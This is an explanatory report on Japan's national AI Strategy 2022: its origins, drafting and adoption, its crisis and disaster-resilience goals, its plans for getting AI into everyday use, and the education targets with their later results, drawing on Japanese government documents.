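# Japan's AI Strategy 2022

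## What was AI Strategy 2022, and where did it come from?

AI Strategy 2022 is the Japanese government's national policy on artificial intelligence. The Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, a committee of ministers that coordinates science and technology policy, adopted it on 22 April 2022, about seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The policy followed strategies from 2019 and 2021, and it covered most of what a government can do about AI other than regulate it: schools, research institutes, data, help for small companies, the state's own use of AI, disaster response and ethics.

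The English version, Japan's Cabinet Office's *AI Strategy 2022* (2022), has 39 pages of main text in four parts. (Officials drafted the translation with TexTra, a machine translator from a state research institute, which probably explains some of its stranger sentences.) Part I sets out aims and principles. Part II is about crises. Part III is about "implementation in society", the official phrase for social implementation, meaning putting a technology into everyday use in companies, public services and daily life. Part IV carries on older programmes in education, research, data, digital government, small business and ethics. Five objectives run through the whole:

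- **Objective 0, crises:** build the organisation and technology to protect lives and property in pandemics and large disasters.
- **Objective 1, people:** train people for the AI era better than any other country, and attract more from abroad.
- **Objective 2, industry:** lead the world in applying AI in "real-world industries" such as medicine, farming, logistics and manufacturing.
- **Objective 3, technology:** develop the technologies for a "sustainable society with diversity", and the arrangements to run them.
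- **Objective 4, international work:** lead an international network for AI research, education and social infrastructure.

AI Strategy 2022 defines AI broadly, as any system that performs functions people regard as intelligent, whether or not it uses machine learning, saying in a footnote that a strict technical definition would not be meaningful. It would almost certainly have needed a tighter definition if it had been a law that put duties on companies.

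### From 2019 to 2022

Objectives 1 to 4 date from AI Strategy 2019, which the same council adopted on 11 June 2019. AI Strategy 2021, of 11 June 2021, added the crisis objective ahead of them, which is why the numbering starts from zero.

Sources differ on whether Japan's AI strategy began in 2019. In a February 2022 draft, *ＡＩ戦略 2022（素案）*, Cabinet Office officials wrote that Japan had made its first AI strategy in 2019, but they later dropped the sentence. Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, begins with an AI technology strategy of March 2017, which followed instructions from Prime Minister Shinzo Abe. Ichikawa writes that its execution went somewhat astray because the government's frameworks were inconsistent. A new advisory body then produced the 2019 strategy, which concentrated on people and research.

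The 2021 strategy was modest. The February draft refers to it only as a "follow-up", and it left the crisis objective without detailed goals. Most of its work continued what the 2019 strategy had begun, as a later progress report, the Cabinet Office's *「ＡＩ戦略 2021」の取組状況詳細* (2022), shows. Education reform takes up the first 36 pages of that report, and ethics takes up three.

AI Strategy 2022 added concrete goals for the crisis objective and a new set of goals for getting AI into use. Ichikawa describes the result as a shift of focus to deployment, which is right about the new material. But Part IV continued the older programmes under nearly the same headings, so anyone who reads only Parts II and III will overestimate how much changed.

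### Society 5.0 and the principles of 2019

The strategy's stated purpose was to help solve global problems "through the realization of Society 5.0", and to overcome Japan's own social problems and make its industry more competitive. Society 5.0 is the Japanese government's name for a future society that joins physical and digital space to solve social problems. It is numbered as the fifth stage of society, after hunting and gathering, farming, industry and information. The Cabinet's five-year science plan of March 2021 set 2025 as the date for achieving it and described it as a sustainable, resilient and safe society in which each person can pursue their own kind of well-being. That aim is broad enough to fit almost any digital project, so it was convenient for a dozen ministries to adopt, but it gave little basis for judging whether any of them had succeeded.

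The ethical basis came from a separate document of March 2019, the Government of Japan's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*. It rests on three ideas:

- dignity, meaning a society that respects human dignity;
- diversity and inclusion, meaning one where people of different backgrounds can pursue different kinds of happiness;
- sustainability.

AI Strategy 2022 opens by listing problems that Japan was facing before other countries, including an ageing population, labour shortages and rural depopulation. It presents AI as a key technology for overcoming them.

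In the 2022 strategy, the government promised to respect these principles and told companies that they needed to comply with them, but it provided no way of checking. Very little of the text is about ethics or governance. By Ichikawa's count, 2.5 per cent of its sentences are about AI governance, compared with 24 per cent in Britain's national strategy of 2021, 26 per cent on the US government's AI website and 65 per cent in the European Union's white paper of 2020. Britain's strategy is the fairest comparison, because the EU paper was a prelude to regulation and the American item is a website, and Britain's share is still almost ten times Japan's. This is partly because Japan handled governance elsewhere. The economy ministry (METI) had issued non-binding guidelines for companies three months before the strategy.

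### Why the government wanted a revision

An official review at the end of fiscal 2020 (March 2021) found that 154 of the 171 measures due by then, or 90 per cent, were going to plan. The Japanese slides that give this figure, the Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ戦略2022の概要* (2022), add that many measures were still under way and that people could not yet fully feel the effects. The Cabinet Office's English slides, *AI Strategy 2022* (August 2022), are milder, stating that the benefits of "some measures" had not yet won wide recognition. The strategy's main text is closer to the Japanese slides. It lists training, industrial competitiveness, a sustainable society and research, which cover most of the 2019 strategy's aims, as areas where the effects had yet to show.

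Both findings can be true, because the 90 per cent figure is the share of work that was on schedule. The results in the slides are also counts of activity. By September 2021, 116 organisations had joined a national AI research network, and smart-farming trials ran in 148 districts in fiscal 2020. The slides give no figure for what the farms gained.

The Cabinet Office wrote that the response to COVID-19 had exposed "an unbelievable delay in our country's digitization" in both government and business. Many of the obstacles were more basic than AI. It was unclear who owned various kinds of data, and offices still passed information around on paper. The government had launched a Digital Agency in 2021 to deal with this, and the Cabinet Office wanted AI policy to take account of the new agency.

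Then there was the competition. In the slides officials called AI essential to national security and to preserving democracy, and set Japan beside three rivals:

- The European Commission had proposed rules in April 2021 that sorted AI systems into four levels of risk, with fines of up to 30 million euros.
- The United States appears with non-defence AI spending of $32 billion a year by 2026. That was the figure an American advisory commission had recommended, not an approved budget.
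- China had announced a five-year plan in March 2021 that sped up the use of AI to strengthen its armed forces.

A draft law, a spending target and a military programme are quite different things, so the comparison conveys urgency better than it measures how far behind Japan was.

Ichikawa links the repeated revisions to a shortage of AI expertise in government. Only METI and the communications ministry had any, and theirs was limited. The Cabinet Office, which writes strategies for the whole government, depended on staff on short transfers from those two ministries. Ichikawa doesn't show that this caused the revisions, and the pandemic was a good reason to revise a plan. Still, high staff turnover would help explain why the government kept issuing new strategies before it could see what the old ones had done.

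### Who wrote it

The New AI Strategy Review Study Group drafted the strategy under Hiroaki Kitano, the head of Sony Computer Science Laboratories. It had four other members: Kazuhito Ataka, a Keio University professor and chief strategy officer of Yahoo Japan; Kazuhiro Obara, a writer and futurist; Shiho Moriai, who directed cybersecurity research at the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology; and Noriko Rzonca, chief digital officer of the oil company Cosmo Energy. Officials from across the ministries and researchers from state institutes also sat in, according to the minutes of a November 2021 session, *第 2 回 新 AI 戦略検討会議 議事要旨* (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2021).

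Above the study group stood the AI Strategy Implementation Council, the expert body that advised the government on its AI strategies. Its chairman was Yuichiro Anzai, chief executive of the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research, and Kitano was a member of it too. (It is a different body from the similarly named AI Strategy Council, which the government created in 2023.)

The members influenced the text. The drafters took the idea of a "double harvest loop", in which a service collects data that then improves the service, from a book Obara had co-written the year before. A passage on the fragility of heavily computerised cities cites an article by Kitano. At the meeting of 24 February 2022, someone pointed out that the draft seemed to neglect the use of AI to defend computer networks. The secretariat replied that the draft did cover this, but in scattered places towards the back, and agreed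 to bring it forward. The final text has a paragraph on the subject in Part II.

Other comments at that meeting had less effect. The Cabinet Office's minutes, *第５回 新ＡＩ戦略検討会議 議事要旨* (2022), do not name the speakers. One said that Japanese discussions of responsible AI tend to focus on explainability, while Americans and Europeans also consider ethics, inclusion and fairness. The secretariat replied that an international meeting planned for later that year in Japan would cover the wider subject. Explainable AI is still the leading example of "Responsible AI" in the final text.

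### A council decision, an annex and no budget

Ministers adopted the strategy at a twenty-minute meeting that began at 7:59 a.m., chaired by Chief Cabinet Secretary Hirokazu Matsuno. A new quantum technology strategy came before it on the agenda (Japan's Cabinet Office's *第１１回統合イノベーション戦略推進会議議事録* (2022)). The AI strategy was a council decision, which ranks below a statute and a decision of the full Cabinet. The Diet, Japan's parliament, did not vote on it, and it was not legally binding on companies. Its only force was administrative, since ministries would have found it awkward to ignore a plan that their own ministers had just approved.

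The strategy gained some authority within six weeks. On 2 June it was on the agenda of the government's top science council, with Prime Minister Fumio Kishida presiding, according to Japan's Cabinet Office's *第６１回総合科学技術・イノベーション会議議事録* (2022). The next day the Cabinet adopted the Cabinet Office's *Integrated Innovation Strategy 2022* (2022), the yearly action plan for all science and technology policy. Its short passage on AI names AI Strategy 2022 as its basis and restates the new goals of Parts II and III as priorities. The Cabinet therefore endorsed those goals, but as part of a plan that also covered biotechnology, quantum technology, materials, space and the oceans.

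The main text of the AI strategy assigns hardly any tasks to particular ministries. An annex lists the measures by ministry, and the main ones also appear in the Cabinet Office's Japanese slides. The transport ministry was to build a national data platform and three-dimensional city models. The health ministry was to develop a nationwide AI tool to help child guidance centres judge which cases are urgent. The communications ministry was to collect and build Japanese-language datasets and large language models, a measure that takes up one line in a long table and probably seemed less important then than it does now.

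Much of this may not have been new. At the February meeting, one participant said that each ministry seemed to be adjusting its current work to fit the strategy, and that the list would be more forceful if they started from the objectives. The entry for strengthening Japan's global networks still read "under adjustment". The April slides support this criticism. They list a single education ministry project, research on forecasting weather, earthquakes, floods and landslides, under four different goals. Some of that repetition occurs because the drafters listed several of their own targets twice. But one of the four goals is "resilient and responsible AI", and it is unclear how the project contributes to it.

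The strategy's main text contains no budget figure, and its tables of measures have no column for one. The secretariat told the study group that ministries had mainly put forward measures paid for from budget funds, so the money came through each ministry's ordinary budget and the strategy had no fund of its own. The Cabinet's science plan set government research spending at about 30 trillion yen over five years from fiscal 2021, of which some 12.4 trillion was in place by the first budget for fiscal 2022. Those totals covered all of science and technology, and the Cabinet Office did not specify a share for AI when it set them.

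### Economic security

Economic security, which in Japanese usage means protecting supply chains and important technologies from foreign pressure or loss, was a new concern in the policy climate of 2022. Kishida's government, in office since October 2021, had made it a pillar of its economic programme, and the Diet passed a law on it in May 2022. It is the subject of one of the AI strategy's six points on how the government should proceed. AI Strategy 2022 says that the government needed to coordinate its measures and set priorities across ministries because various economic-security initiatives were under consideration for technologies including AI.

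That is a promise to coordinate, without a programme to carry it out. The draft that went to Anzai's council in April, the Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ戦略 2022（案）* (2022), already included the point. Before adoption, officials added a related point on seeking synergies with quantum technology, biotechnology and materials. The concern also appears later, in items such as a call to choose partner countries carefully, a review of data rules to keep sensitive technology from leaking abroad, and a line in the slides for defence ministry research on military uses of AI.

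The government emphasized economic security more when presenting the strategy than in the strategy itself. Economic security was one of the three introductory points in the Cabinet Office's single-page summary for ministers, *「ＡＩ戦略2022」の概要*. The public broadcaster NHK, in a report relayed by Helsel (2022) in *Japan compiles new strategy on quantum tech, AI*, covered the quantum and AI plans together as a story about economic security and disaster management. Of those two subjects, the strategy devotes a whole part only to disasters.

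## How was AI meant to help Japan through disasters and pandemics?

Part II of the strategy sets out Strategic Objective 0, which covers crises, and starts by listing many dangers. A large earthquake could strike under Tokyo or along the Nankai Trough, a fault zone off Japan's Pacific coast. Mount Fuji could erupt. Climate change was making heavy rain more frequent and severe, and another pandemic could follow COVID-19, perhaps from bird flu. The population was also shrinking, public finances were in a very poor state, and digitisation was late.

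Japan's Cabinet Office treated all of this as one crisis, because the slow decline was weakening the country's ability to recover from a sudden shock. Officials wrote that AI alone could not overcome these problems but could serve as "a catalyst to break the existing blockage".

The link is reasonable because a country with fewer workers and more debt will take longer to rebuild, and offices that run on paper will respond slowly. But the strategy's idea of crisis is so broad that almost any digital or export project could count as preparation for one, and some of its measures qualify only because of that breadth.

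Japan's AI Strategy 2022 also argued from history. Great earthquakes struck along the Nankai Trough in the 1850s, not long before the shogunate fell, and again around the end of the Pacific War, before decades of rapid growth. The strategy concluded that Japan should plan both for the next such earthquake and for the country it wanted to become afterward. The advice is good, but the history is weak support for it, since foreign pressure and defeat in war are much more obvious causes of those two turning points.

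In 2021 the objective had a vaguer name, "dealing with the non-everyday", according to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略2021の大目標と具体目標の一覧* (2022), and the Cabinet Office's later report on that year's work has no chapter on crises. In January 2022 someone suggested to the study group the goals of national resilience, planetary resilience, and the resilience of AI and computer networks themselves, according to the Cabinet Office's *第 4 回 新 AI 戦略検討会議 議事要旨* (2022). The three goals of Part II closely follow this suggestion. Under them the final text has five specific targets, none with a number or a deadline.

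### Digital twins

National resilience means Japan's ability to withstand and recover from disasters, pandemics and similar shocks. The strategy's main tool for it was the digital twin, a computer model of a real place or system, kept up to date with data and used to simulate what may happen to it. AI would use the twin to help officials at every stage, from predicting a disaster to rebuilding afterwards. Twins were also meant to improve ordinary administration, support new private services and help protect civilians in an armed attack. Much of this came from a government working group on disaster technology, whose recommendations the strategy described as a premise of the plan.

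The most concrete passage in Part II is a footnote. It lists eight simulations that should run together and update one another as a disaster unfolds. In a city that has just had a large earthquake, they might work like this:

1. **Weather and terrain:** forecasts of rain, combined with a model of the slopes, show where loosened ground is in most danger.
2. **Ground damage:** the twin predicts landslides and collapsed river banks.
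3. **People:** it estimates where people are just after the shaking and which way they are moving.
4. **Rescue:** it predicts how the fire service, police, Self-Defense Forces (Japan's military) and allied forces will deploy, and where they will get stuck.
5. **Infrastructure:** it estimates the damage to power, water, sewerage, roads and waste treatment, and what repairs will require.
6. **Evacuation:** it identifies shelters and tracks conditions there.
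7. **Supplies:** it finds where food and other necessities will run short.
8. **Government:** it shows where central and local authorities are failing to coordinate.

The value would come from linking the simulations. Suppose heavy rain is approaching a slope that the earthquake has loosened. The ground simulation predicts a landslide across the main road, so the rescue simulation reroutes fire crews. The supply simulation then predicts that a shelter beyond the slide will run out of water. Officials could compare the likely effects of clearing the road and of moving the people before choosing. If they move the people, the population and shelter forecasts change too.

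All this would take a constant flow of data about every part of the city. The footnote also calls for computing spread over several places, models that operators can alter during the event, trained staff, and sensors with communications and electricity that keep working in a disaster. The electricity is probably the hardest part. An earthquake that cuts power and mobile networks also cuts off the data, usually in the worst-hit districts first, so the twin could show an out-of-date picture of the places rescuers most need to see. The strategy asks for a robust supply but does not explain who would build it or pay for it.

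The list also doesn't name collapsed buildings, fire or tsunamis, which is surprising for a country worried about earthquakes. The strategy gives the list as an example, and a separate education ministry project did cover forecasts of shaking. But a digital twin of Tokyo without fires or collapsed buildings would miss much of what kills people in an earthquake.

### Who would run the twins?

The study group raised practical doubts about this at its meeting of 24 February 2022. The Cabinet Office's minutes record a comment that much would depend on how the three-dimensional city models would work in each kind of disaster, such as a tsunami or an earthquake. Coverage was also a problem, because the areas where nobody builds such models are often the ones that disasters hit, and many local governments were making little progress.

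The secretariat admitted that the government was still discussing which ministry would operate the digital twins and how to bring them together. It thought the most promising route was the next phase of the Strategic Innovation Promotion Program (SIP), the Cabinet Office's cross-ministry research programme, which already listed digital twins as a planned subject. Ministries would join the programme, build something usable and work out later how to run it. A participant replied that different ministries could own different parts as long as the data fitted together and someone could operate the whole system. The participant suggested that a proper systems architect, perhaps from the Digital Agency, should design it.

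A research programme is a sensible place to build a prototype, but it is less obviously suited to running a system that has to work at any hour ten years later. The minutes record no reply about the places without models.

### PLATEAU and the disaster research

The largest relevant project was Project PLATEAU, in which the transport ministry works with local governments to build three-dimensional city models and publish them as open data. It started in fiscal 2020, before the government added the crisis objective. A March 2024 ministry plan, published by the Cabinet Office, puts coverage at about 200 cities by the end of that month and cites a government target of 500 by fiscal 2027. The ministry expected to cover about 250 cities by March 2025, according to its *日本の都市デジタルツイン実現プロジェクト「PLATEAU（プラトー）」* (2022, updated in 2024). The models then covered some 20 million buildings and 29,000 square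 kilometres, in areas with 46.6 per cent of the population.

That is fast growth, but the February criticism still applied. Most of Japan's roughly 1,700 municipalities had no model, although the cities that did were home to nearly half the country's people. Local governments were starting to close the gap. The ministry had commissioned all the first year's models, but local governments were responsible for 60 of the 65 cities added in fiscal 2023.

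Disaster preparation is a major use of the models. In fiscal 2024, the transport ministry listed 57 local projects, 23 of them under disaster and crime prevention. Most of these 23 display the risk of floods or landslides. Itabashi, a ward of Tokyo, was simulating how fire spreads, and Ino, a small town in Kochi, was modelling floods over time and debris flows. An earlier project in Itabashi showed residents how their escape routes would narrow as the water rose. These tools are useful for preparing people, but they fall far short of eight simulations running live during an emergency.

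According to the March 2024 plan, the city models could not yet represent the insides of buildings, underground structures, or data that change over time. Detailed models still took a lot of manual work, and there was little software for simulating a whole city. The lack of changing data matters most, because without it a model can't track the city as it changes, as a digital twin should.

To fix these problems, the ministry used BRIDGE, a government scheme for getting research results into use. In fiscal 2023 its contractors completed a prototype that simulates how buildings shake in an earthquake. They were to turn it into a product that local officials without engineering skills could use by the end of fiscal 2025. So the simulator had not got past the prototype stage when an earthquake struck the Noto Peninsula on 1 January 2024. (The ordinary city models are a separate matter, since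 a map can be useful without a simulator.)

The secretariat's idea of using SIP was partly carried out. The programme's third phase includes work on a shared database of infrastructure, and officials agreed that SIP would model individual structures while PLATEAU modelled whole cities. BRIDGE would connect the two. This arrangement does not specify who would link the models to rescue teams and food supplies.

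The evidence suggests that AI Strategy 2022 started very little of this work. When ministers adopted the strategy, PLATEAU was already two years old and SIP already had digital twins in its plans. The Cabinet Office's April 2022 overview lists the transport ministry's data platform both as an achievement of the earlier strategies and as a measure still to come. The BRIDGE project began after the strategy was adopted, but its plan cites six other government policies as its basis and not the AI strategy. One of the six, the Cabinet's yearly innovation strategy, had endorsed the AI strategy's goals, so some indirect influence is possible. The AI strategy's crisis targets had no numbers, but the 2022 innovation strategy set a numerical target of making it possible to link disaster data with data from other fields in every prefecture.

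In an April 2023 progress report, the Cabinet Office judged that work was moving steadily towards all the strategy's goals, but singled out digital twins as an area with a lot of room to expand and speed up. The results by then included a prototype system for distributing observation data and a public database of road inspections.

### The data economic zone

The other target under national resilience was a "data economic zone", which would link Japan's data platforms with those of other countries. The drafters reasoned that a company with customers, staff and data abroad could keep operating after a disaster in Japan by using its foreign sites as a backup. Larger markets would also make up for Japan's shrinking one. Their leading example of a partner was India Stack, a set of Indian public systems for digital identity, payments and data sharing. They also wanted to extend WAGRI, a Japanese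 platform for farm data, to other countries.

In February, while the measures for this target were still undecided, one participant hoped for cooperation with something like India Stack, and another comment called for the strategy to specify how far the zone should go. In April, the Cabinet Office listed only one measure, which was to fully launch a "smart food chain system" and expand it abroad to support exports of Japanese food.

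That system traces farm produce and matches supply with demand. SIP was already developing it, so here too the strategy adopted an existing project. By April 2023 officials had reported trials of traceability and logistics, including for exports, and progress in Japan's wider diplomacy on the free flow of data, but nothing on India Stack. Exporters may well have benefited, but the system has little to do with surviving an earthquake, and this looks like the weakest of the five targets.

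### Planetary resilience

AI Strategy 2022 used the term "planetary resilience" for coping with worldwide crises such as climate change and the loss of biodiversity. It cited research suggesting that even the lockdowns of 2020 had done too little for the environment, and concluded that slowing the economy would not be enough and that the structure of industry and cities had to change. AI could help by balancing electricity grids, making farming less harmful to wildlife, improving recycling and forecasting floods in developing countries.

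Prestige was part of the motive. At the January meeting, a participant argued that Japan would win no respect, and could not compete globally, if it worked only on its own problems. The final text is similarly ambitious, calling for Japanese leadership and comparing the task to "global scale terraformation technology". But its target is only the "application of AI in the area of sustainability", which a single successful project would arguably meet.

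The projects themselves were more practical. The agriculture ministry tested smart farming and developed an AI system for breeding crops. The environment ministry built a new model for estimating carbon dioxide levels from the readings of GOSAT-GW, a satellite that observes greenhouse gases and the water cycle. The Cabinet Office's progress report includes one measurable aim, that nearly all of Japan's principal farmers should be using data by 2025, but this was a general government target and does not appear in Part II.

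### Resilient and responsible AI

The more a city relies on computers, the more it suffers when they fail or someone attacks them. AI Strategy 2022 therefore made trustworthy AI a condition for everything else in Part II. In the strategy, responsible AI means AI that is explainable, fair, secure and respectful of privacy.

Explainable AI and federated learning get most of the attention. Explainable AI gives people reasons for a system's output, so an official can check why it rates one district as more dangerous than another. Federated learning trains a shared model without gathering the data in one place. Each hospital, company or country trains the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model. AI Strategy 2022 proposed using federated learning for services that learn from several countries' data, which tied it to the data economic zone.

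On security, they distinguished between protecting AI systems from attack ("Security for AI") and using AI to defend computer networks ("AI for Security"). They argued that network defence needed AI because people could no longer keep up. One member of the January meeting described cybersecurity as a contest between states that humans could not fight manually. Another wanted the strategy to consider how to protect society from people who use AI irresponsibly. Part II treats that mainly as a cyber defence issue.

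The strategy did worse on fairness. According to the minutes, the February complaint that Japan reduces "responsible" to "explainable" included a useful distinction between people who lose out because they cannot use a service at all and those who lose out because an algorithm treats them unjustly. Foreign residents were the example. A state institute already had translation technology that could help them, but nobody had turned it into a plan of action. The secretariat had responded to the complaint by pointing to an international meeting, which took place in Tokyo later that year.

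The critics were right about the final text. One sentence says that digital infrastructure should be fair and transparent, but the two specific targets concern explainable AI and cybersecurity. Explanations can help people spot unfair treatment, but a fully explainable system can still discriminate. Explaining how a model produced an evacuation warning also doesn't help a resident who cannot read the warning.

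The results up to April 2023 follow the same pattern. Officials reported a revised guideline on the quality of machine learning, an algorithm that makes AI systems harder to fool with deliberately misleading inputs, and a method for collecting information about security incidents from the web. They listed no work on fairness under this goal.

### Where did the pandemics go?

Strategic Objective 0 names pandemics before disasters, and COVID-19 was a large part of the reason for having it, but none of the five targets is about infectious disease. The Cabinet Office's April overview refers to the need to be "Pandemic-Ready", but none of the 15 different measures it lists under the crisis goals deals with outbreaks or belongs to the health ministry. The closest measure to outbreak response is a research project on AI for medical diagnosis, listed under responsible AI. The eight linked simulations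 do not include the spread of infection or the state of hospitals.

When the science minister summarized the draft that month, he had already dropped pandemics and introduced the part on crises by describing Japan as a disaster-prone country. The results in the April 2023 progress report don't mention pandemics either.

The AI strategy can be partly defended because, as someone pointed out at the January meeting, it did not have to contain every project. Other ministries could carry on with their own work as long as the strategy connected with it. The health ministry had plenty of its own work during the pandemic, but Part II does not connect with it. A target for predicting hospital demand or detecting outbreaks early would have fitted easily and given the health ministry something to report on.

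## How did the strategy try to get AI into everyday use?

Part III of the strategy starts with the complaint that workplaces and households made little use of AI, even though some Japanese companies and research institutes could build excellent AI. Japan's Cabinet Office blamed this mainly on attitudes. Many people thought of AI as a way to replace workers and cut costs, so they overlooked most of its uses. The United States was quickly transforming itself with AI, while many Japanese had not noticed, complained about their country's inefficient customs, or assumed that Japan would soon catch up.

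The diagnosis is plausible, but Part III has no figures on AI use in Japan or anywhere else, so it is hard to tell how far behind the country was or how much attitudes contributed. Part III also lists more practical obstacles, such as a shortage of specialists and data that AI systems could not easily use. The Cabinet Office's English slides from August 2022 add the view that Japanese users expect excessively high quality from AI.

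### Three assumptions to drop

Japan's AI Strategy 2022 tried to get people to give up three beliefs, one of which was that AI replaces human work. It accepted that AI should replace people where it is more accurate than they are, or where some mistakes are tolerable. But many everyday tasks need broad judgment, and in some, such as surgery, one error can kill. A company that considers only full replacement will therefore find few uses for AI, and would find many more by having AI do part of a job and a person do the rest.

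Another was that only engineers can understand AI. The drafters thought managers could learn what AI does from the businesses already using it. A company could then buy AI instead of building it, or borrow the useful parts of another company's AI business model and compete on something else. This is probably the most practical advice in Part III, especially for small firms that can't hire a machine-learning specialist. But Part III doesn't discuss whose AI companies would buy, a question the government took up later when it supported Japanese models.

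The last belief was that everything depends on data, so a company without much of it can't win. AI Strategy 2022 argued that a company can start with a service and collect data through it.

### The data loop

This is the "harvest loop" from the book that Obara co-wrote, and it has four steps:

1. A company offers a service that people find useful.
2. People use it, and their use produces data.
3. The company improves its AI with the data.
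4. The better AI improves the service, which attracts more users and produces more data.

In a "double" loop, the accumulated data also becomes valuable in its own right and leads to further data. The strategy gives only an outline of its example, the farm-data platform WAGRI. Suppose a company uses WAGRI to build an app that predicts when cabbages will be ready to pick. Growers record the actual dates, and the company uses these records to correct its predictions. More growers sign up, including some in different climates abroad, which gives the company data it could not have collected in Japan.

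The second loop begins when someone else uses the records. A shipper can book refrigerated trucks based on the predicted harvest. The trucks and shops then produce data on how well the cabbages kept and where they sold, which can help growers decide what to plant. The strategy mentions links to both a food-tracing system and refrigerated transport.

The loop is a good model of how many internet companies grew, but it suits farming less well because a cabbage field gives a few results a year, while a search engine gets feedback every second. The loop also favours whoever already has users, so a newcomer has to find customers rather than data. Because WAGRI is a shared platform, the loop works only if growers, app makers and shippers agree to pass their data back to each other.

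According to minutes from Japan's Cabinet Office, one participant at the study group's February 2022 meeting said a key test would be how firmly the loop was established in practice and how far the old assumptions were abandoned. The strategy has no indicator to measure either.

### Why "real-world industries"?

AI Strategy 2022 called for Japan to apply AI mainly in "real-world industries", which create value through contact with people, nature or machines. It left online shopping and social networks, which operate almost entirely in cyberspace, for future discussion.

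AI Strategy 2022 argued that Japan had lost the first round of digital transformation, which took place online, to American companies. The next round would combine physical and digital space, where Japan's experience with machines and materials should be more useful. Real-world industries also had vast amounts of information that nobody had yet collected systematically.

To show how much was at stake, the strategy compares labour productivity, the value produced in an hour of work, in 2019. The figures allow for differences in prices between countries:

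| Country | Output per hour worked |
|---|---|
| United States | $71.6 |
| Germany | $66.7 |
| United Kingdom | $59.8 |
| Japan | $47.6 |

Japan's productivity was about a third below that of the United States and a fifth below Britain's. The drafters concluded that closing the gap would take an "extremely drastic reform" of industry. That may be right, but national averages don't show how much of the gap comes from factories, farms and hospitals, and how much from shops, offices or the online services that the strategy put off. The drafters called productivity a possible measure of competitiveness but set no target or deadline for it, and they acknowledged that the objective also depended on other policies.

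### The five goals

Part III named deep learning, the kind of machine learning based on many-layered neural networks, as the priority field because of its wide use in recognising images and processing language. It then set five goals, each with specific targets:

| Goal | Specific targets |
|---|---|
| Make AI more reliable | Responsible AI, such as explainable AI; research that combines AI and cybersecurity |
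| Improve the data behind AI | Digital twins; better research and clinical data; ways to use confidential data safely |
| Provide people and suitable rules | More movement of researchers between countries; technical information and practical training from national institutes; a review of data rules |
| Use AI in government | Stronger teams for introducing AI in ministries; lasting cycles of improvement that collect data through use |
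| Combine AI with Japanese strengths | More AI in medicine, drug discovery and materials science; AI in cultural industries; AI for seven domestic problems, from elderly care and farming to security |

Three of the 13 targets repeat items from the part on crises. None of the 13 has a number or a deadline, so a ministry could show that it had done something towards each target, but nobody could say when any had been met.

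Japan's AI Strategy 2022 says that Japanese students were becoming more inward-looking, and that money and language kept them from studying abroad. It also calls for research assistants' pay to follow the going rate in the relevant industry instead of a uniform scale for every academic field. This was sensible, since universities were competing with industry for the same people, but it did not become a target.

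On government, Japan's AI Strategy 2022 noted that most ministries had yet to make full use of AI and warned them not to hold back a changing economy by sticking to old methods. Ministries were to choose general-purpose products already on the market over building AI into complicated government systems. But the Cabinet Office's April 2022 list of measures has only three entries under this goal, and none would give ordinary officials an off-the-shelf AI product. The entries are the tool for child guidance centres, a scheme to promote new technology in infrastructure maintenance, and research on machine translation.

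The fifth goal had the most substance. Drug discovery and materials science depend on searching huge numbers of possible molecules, and Japan already had good data and laboratories in both fields. The health ministry planned to use AI on whole-genome and clinical data to find targets for new drugs, and the economy ministry planned to make manufacturing processes more efficient. The cultural part was less developed. The strategy mentions anime, food and tourism, but the April list has measures for interpreting and foreign tourists and none for anime.

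### The education targets

The clearest numbers are in Part IV. With 2025 in mind, the government wanted:

- basic literacy in mathematics, data science and AI for all high-school graduates, about a million a year;
- the same at an elementary university level for all university and technical-college graduates, about 500,000 a year;
- the ability to apply AI in their own subject for about 250,000 of those graduates;
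- about 2,000 experts a year, including 100 of the very top class;
- training opportunities for about a million adults a year.

The footnotes show how officials reached some of these figures. For the 250,000, they took all 160,000 students in a year-group of science, engineering, agriculture and medical subjects, added about 30 per cent of those in the humanities and social sciences, and rounded down. For adults, they wanted a quarter of the 60 million workforce, or 15 million people, to have basic AI skills within ten years. New graduates would supply 5 million of these, which left 10 million to train, or a million a year.

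The target of 2,000 experts has a weaker basis. Officials started from the number of companies with at least a billion yen in capital, about 6,000, but did not explain how they got from there to 2,000. The number of large companies is also a poor guide to how many experts those companies need. Officials based the target for top-class experts on the number of industries, about 500.

Most of the measurable progress has come through a certification scheme for university and college courses. Its literacy level began in 2021 and its applied level in 2022. The figures for the first two years listed below come from slides on the economy ministry's website, 経済産業省's *数理・データサイエンス・AI教育プログラム認定制度* (2024) and *数理・データサイエンス・AI教育プログラム認定制度* (2025). The 2026 figures come from the education ministry.

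| August | Literacy courses | Places a year | Applied courses | Places a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 494 | 500,000 | 243 | 190,000 |
| 2025 | 592 | 550,000 | 366 | 250,000 |
| 2026 | 655 | 610,000 | 421 | 290,000 |
| Target for 2025 | none | 500,000 | none | 250,000 |

The scheme had certified only 78 literacy courses by August 2021, so it has grown quickly, and Japan met both targets on time if they are measured by the number of places. But the targets were about what graduates had learned, and a university can offer every student a place on a course without many of them taking it.

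The University of Fukui's self-review, *2024年度「数理・データサイエンス・AI教育プログラム」自己点検・評価結果* (福井大学, 2025), reports that 3,435 students were eligible for the literacy programme but only 408 completed it in the 2024 academic year. The eligible students probably span several year-groups, so the completion rate is likely higher than the 12 per cent these figures suggest, and Fukui may not be typical of other universities. In its engineering faculty, 2,373 students were eligible for the applied programme and none had completed it, perhaps because it was new.

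The literacy courses are also short. Of the 46 that the education ministry newly certified in 2026, 30 require two credits or fewer, about one class for one term. That is enough for an introduction, and the target required only that.

The other education targets are harder to check. A March 2026 chart in the education ministry's *数理・データサイエンス・AI教育の推進* (文部科学省, 2026) repeats the targets for high-school graduates and experts but gives results only for the two levels of certified course. There are signs of growth in expert training. The number of universities with a data-science faculty or department rose from 4 in 2020 to 40 in 2025, according to *AI時代を支える 新たな統計エキスパート人材育成* (2026) by 統計エキスパート人材育成コンソーシアム, a consortium that trains statisticians. The consortium also reported a marked shortage of people to teach statistics in these faculties and departments. The adult target was only to provide "opportunities",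 so free online courses could meet it whether or not a million people a year finished them.

AI Strategy 2022 kept these targets from the 2019 strategy, so its most measurable success began there. The education ministry still cited the 2019 strategy as the basis for the applied courses when it revised their rules in March 2026.

### How much AI do companies and people use?

The newest official figures on use cover generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code. They show whether Japan still has the problem described in Part III, but they can't show what the 2022 strategy achieved, because ChatGPT and its competitors changed what people could do with AI soon after ministers adopted the strategy.

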